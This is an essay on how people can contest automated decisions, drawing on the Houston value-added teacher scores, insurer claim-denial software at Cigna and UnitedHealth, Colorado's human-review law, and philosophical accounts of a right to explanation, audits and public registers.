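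Loomis and the Houston teachers faced similar secrecy, but their cases ended differently. Smith's opinion describes the COMPAS score in *Loomis* as a factor that didn't determine the sentence, whereas Houston had given low scores as its reason for ending contracts. The distinction makes sense in clear cases, but one factor among several can still decide a close one.

### A reviewer who looks at the evidence

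In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica used internal company documents to report how the American health insurer Cigna rejected claims. Cigna's software checked whether each test a doctor had ordered matched the patient's diagnosis on a company list. If it didn't, the claim went to a Cigna doctor, who could reject claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, these doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to an estimate in one of the documents, 5% of patients would appeal.

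These are a news organisation's findings, and no court has confirmed them. Cigna called the reporting misleading. It described the software as simple matching, not AI, and pointed out that the software applied to routine tests patients had already had. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their case continue. The timing helps Cigna's defence, because nobody went without the test, but patients still got the bill, and nobody had considered whether the mismatch had a good medical reason.

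Colorado's law defines the kind of review that was missing. In a "meaningful human review", the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and the training to carry out the review. She must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and be someone who "does not default to the system output". She also needs to know the tool's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind its output.

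This is a good definition, and most of it is easy to check. Without a test such as planted errors, it is harder to tell whether a reviewer accepts the output by default.

The right is much weaker than the definition. The deployer has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the law leaves it to the attorney general to clarify what that requires. Applicants can have wrong facts about themselves corrected, but the law doesn't require the correction of "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". An applicant could have the date she left a job corrected, but if she thinks the tool counts career gaps too heavily against her, she depends on the reviewer agreeing.

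The right also largely does not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers, unless they are making decisions about jobs. A patient in the Cigna case could therefore not rely on it.

### Time before the harm

Another health insurance case shows why a good appeal can come too late. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used software called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private companies run for older Americans with government money. Patients' families sued in November 2023.

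The family of Gene Lokken, 91, says UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care after he broke his leg and ankle, although his doctors thought he still needed it. They appealed without success and paid more than $12,000 a month themselves for about a year, until he died. The lawsuit alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment, that over 90% of the denials patients challenged were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

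UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides what it will pay for, and says the tool helps people plan care. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract go ahead, without ruling on whether the allegations were true. The 0.2% may not describe UnitedHealth's patients. KFF, a health policy research organisation, had published about the same figure for plans sold on public marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance.

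Separately from the lawsuit, a US Senate subcommittee obtained data from the company and reported in 2024 that the company had refused 10.9% of requests for this kind of care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. These figures don't show that the software caused the increase. KFF counted appeals across all Medicare Advantage insurers, whether or not they used such tools. In 2023 the insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior approval of treatment. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

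The 81.7% isn't an error rate. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and an insurer may change its mind because a doctor sends in a missing document. But the two percentages together show how little the appeals control. If *a* is the share of denials that people appeal and *r* is the share of appeals that succeed, the share of denials that stand is

1 − *ar*

With KFF's figures, the share of denials that stood is 1 − 0.117 × 0.817, or about 90%. Reviewers saw about one in nine denials and changed most of those. Appeals reversed roughly 306,000 denials, while 2.8 million went unchallenged. If just one in nine of the unchallenged denials would have been reversed on appeal, more people lost care they could have had than gained it by appealing.

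Nearly all the patients who didn't appeal may have had weak cases. An insurer could find out by reviewing a random sample of unchallenged denials. Until it does, its power is unchecked, even if it uses that power well, because nine out of ten of its initial decisions are final and those that are reviewed are usually reversed. Appeals also give the insurer little reason to be more careful, because when it loses one, it mostly pays for care it would have owed anyway.

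Delay weakens the check further. A patient who has to leave a nursing home this week may need to pay for next week herself or go home, and winning three months later won't give her back the therapy she missed. One remedy is to continue the care until the appeal ends. That costs the insurer money when the denial was right, but an insurer can pay for a few extra weeks of care more easily than a patient can go without it. This remedy doesn't work as well for job applicants, because an employer can't hold a job open in the same way. CK, who wanted a phone, got her answer from the CJEU more than five years after an Austrian court had ruled in her favour.

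### A remedy that reaches the system

When a Houston teacher's score was wrong, the district wouldn't correct it promptly. *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017) quotes the district's explanation that correcting one teacher's information would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district and paying for it again, and that the new run might change every other teacher's report. Judge Smith was troubled that the district put cost before accuracy, but he was more concerned about the system's "house-of-cards fragility", since one teacher's wrong score could affect everyone else's.

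Institutions more often correct a single case than fix the fault that caused it. An insurer can reverse thousands of denials for the same reason without changing the software that produced them. Each patient then has to find the fault again, and those who don't appeal never benefit from other patients' successful appeals.

The Houston teachers settled their lawsuit with the district in October 2017, as Loewus (2017) reports in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of value-added scores as long as the teachers couldn't verify them. Because this remedy applied to the whole system, it also protected teachers who had never complained.

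### To whom an explanation is owed

In "The Right to Explanation" (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends an individual right to explanation based on what she calls *informed self-advocacy*. People need to be able to represent their own interests to the institutions that make decisions about them. They therefore have to know the rules in advance, so that they can plan, and learn afterwards how the institution applied them, so that they can object. For example, an applicant who doesn't know that her career gap counted against her can't explain that she was ill at the time.

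Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that, with rare exceptions, people who hold power can exercise it legitimately only if they can explain their decisions to those on whose behalf, or with whose permission, they act. An explanation can show whether a system applied the right rules and treated like cases alike, and who authorised it. He compares a society that relies on systems it can't understand to a man who runs his life by his horoscope and so isn't governing himself, however faithfully he follows it.

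On Lazar's view, institutions owe explanations primarily to "we the people" and only secondarily to the person affected. Lazar also distinguishes explaining a decision, which means telling people how and why someone made it, from justifying it, which means trying to show that it was permissible.

Pamuk thinks citizens need the justification. She objects to explanations that tell people what they would have to change to get a different result. The CJEU requires something close to this kind of explanation. Suppose an agency uses software to judge whether a child is at risk, and tells the parents that they would keep their child if they stopped drinking and moved house. The parents have little choice but to obey, and they can't question why moving would help. The explanation makes them better able to reach their goal, but it also gives the state more power over how they live.

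Pamuk also doubts that publishing technical details helps much, because few citizens can interpret them. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, released a lot of information about the tool that helps its staff screen reports of child abuse, and paid for independent evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased against Black or poor families. Pamuk argues that the county never publicly defended its choices to the people most affected in terms they could debate.

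She proposes *system-level justification*, in which officials explain to the public why they built the system, why they chose its target, how well they trained it to meet that target, and who gains and loses. Citizens would then judge the answers by political standards, which may be stricter than the law. Her best example is the algorithm used for England's 2020 exam grades. By her account it broke no law, but people could see how the aim of preserving past results had hurt good students at large state schools. After public protests, the head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant lost their posts.

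Pamuk is right that individual explanations tend not to address the system's purpose. Ji makes a similar point about recourse, which usually begins after someone has decided what counts as success. If the hiring tool predicts how long employees will stay, an applicant can learn how to look like someone who stays, but not whether length of stay is a good measure of job performance.

But the exam grades were unusually well suited to public pressure. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same day, many could compare them with their teachers' predictions, and their parents could vote. The foreign students who lost their visas can't vote in American elections, and a majority of citizens might accept the government's justification for the whole system. Even then, a student whom the system had confused with somebody else would need to know which post had counted against her.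 Pamuk accepts that political accountability needs an engaged public and supplements court challenges rather than replacing them.

Pamuk and Lazar both think institutions answer mainly to the public, so they disagree less than it first appears. They differ more over what the public should judge by. Pamuk reads Lazar as relying on established standards such as proper authorisation and non-discrimination, which the exam algorithm met. She thinks citizens may reject a system even if it meets all of these standards. That seems right when a government chooses a system's target, because that choice is political. But someone with a mistaken date in their file shouldn't have to win a public argument to get it corrected.

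### When people don't know they lost

Appeals work best when people can tell that something went wrong. A patient whose insurer stops paying gets a letter, and her doctor can tell her that she still needs treatment. But the applicant ranked 51st gets the same rejection as the one ranked 900th, and neither knows how good the other applications were.

Suppose 10% of the 950 rejected applicants ask for a review. If they can't judge their own chances, those 95 requests will include on average between five and six of the 55 people who would have taken an interviewee's place. The company would find just as many by reading 95 rejected files at random. The requests might include even fewer of them, because they come from people with the confidence and time to complain.

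Rankings are also harder to contest because moving one person up moves someone else down. If the housing office accepts that complaint number 31 deserved an inspection, the tenant who filed complaint number 30 may lose a visit without having had a chance to respond. In the Houston district, one correction could similarly alter everyone's score. Advice on how to do better also works for only some of the people who receive it. If a company tells all 950 rejected applicants how to reach its fifty-place shortlist, at most fifty of them can get on it next time.

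An audit of rejected cases avoids some of these problems because it can start without a complaint. It can also reveal patterns that no applicant could see from her own rejection, such as a tool rejecting most people with career gaps. But it usually comes too late to help the people in the sample, and a company that audits itself may keep an embarrassing result quiet. An outside auditor or a duty to publish would help prevent that.

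Group actions can force a company to hand over documents, and they can lead to a remedy for people who didn't know they had lost out. But somebody still has to suspect the tool. When Derek Mobley sued Workday, he could point to more than a hundred rejections. An audit that found a pattern early would give such a case a better start.

A public register lists the tools that institutions use. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). People can't learn from a register that a tool rejected them, but a journalist or a union can use it to decide where to look. A register would be more useful if it included what Caputo calls a "Model and System Dossier", a record of a system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. He also proposes treating a sufficiently important update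 as a change to the rule that the system applies, which would require a new public process. People could then object before the new version rejected anyone.

Auditing the rejected cases seems the most important of these measures for a filter, because it doesn't rely on anyone outside the institution noticing a mistake. An appeal is still worth having, since an audit may not include an applicant whose file contains another person's criminal record.

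### Cost, gaming and trade secrets

Institutions often buy these tools because they can't afford to have people examine every case, so they can object that reviews would use up the savings. This objection has some merit in hiring. Most rejected applicants would probably not ask for a review, but a company with 100,000 applicants could still face thousands of requests.

A general exemption for reviews that cost too much would be perverse, because the more people a company rejected by software, the more easily it could claim that reviewing them was impractical. Auditing a sample costs less at that scale. Reading 400 randomly chosen rejected files takes 40 hours and is enough to estimate the share of wrongly rejected applicants to within about five percentage points, whether the company has rejected ten thousand people or a million. The sample will miss rare mistakes, so the company would still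 need some way for individuals to complain. Caputo makes a related point about government agencies, which can often reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions.

Another objection is that people will game a tool once they know what it counts. This is a danger when the tool rewards something easy to fake, but much less so when it counts a nursing licence or medical examination results. Secrecy also favours people who can pay for coaching. The objection is strongest for fraud detection, where a detailed explanation could help a criminal avoid the next check. Colorado's law allows deployers to withhold information that would compromise fraud detection, which is better than keeping every tool secret.

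Pamuk points out a less obvious risk, that people may follow the advice honestly. When they change their behaviour to fit the tool's predictions, the tool becomes more accurate, which makes it harder to argue for replacing it.

Vendors also object that an explanation would reveal their trade secrets. Most people who challenge a decision need to know which facts about them counted, roughly how much, and what would have changed the result. They don't need the source code. When a company claims that even this information is secret, the CJEU requires it to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. This keeps the formula from competitors without letting the company decide alone what to disclose. But the person has to trust an official's reading of a method she can't see, and the official may need an expert,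 as the Austrian court did.

Colorado's law lets deployers withhold trade secrets as long as they tell the person they have done so. The person then knows that information is missing, but the law gives them no right to sue for it.

Smith's answer in the Houston case was simpler. If a public employer uses a secret algorithm to make serious decisions about people's jobs, and the secrecy denies them a fair chance to respond, the court should strike down the policy without ordering the algorithm disclosed. SAS could keep its code secret, but a school district that still wanted to dismiss teachers by score would have to find a vendor willing to let teachers check the scores.
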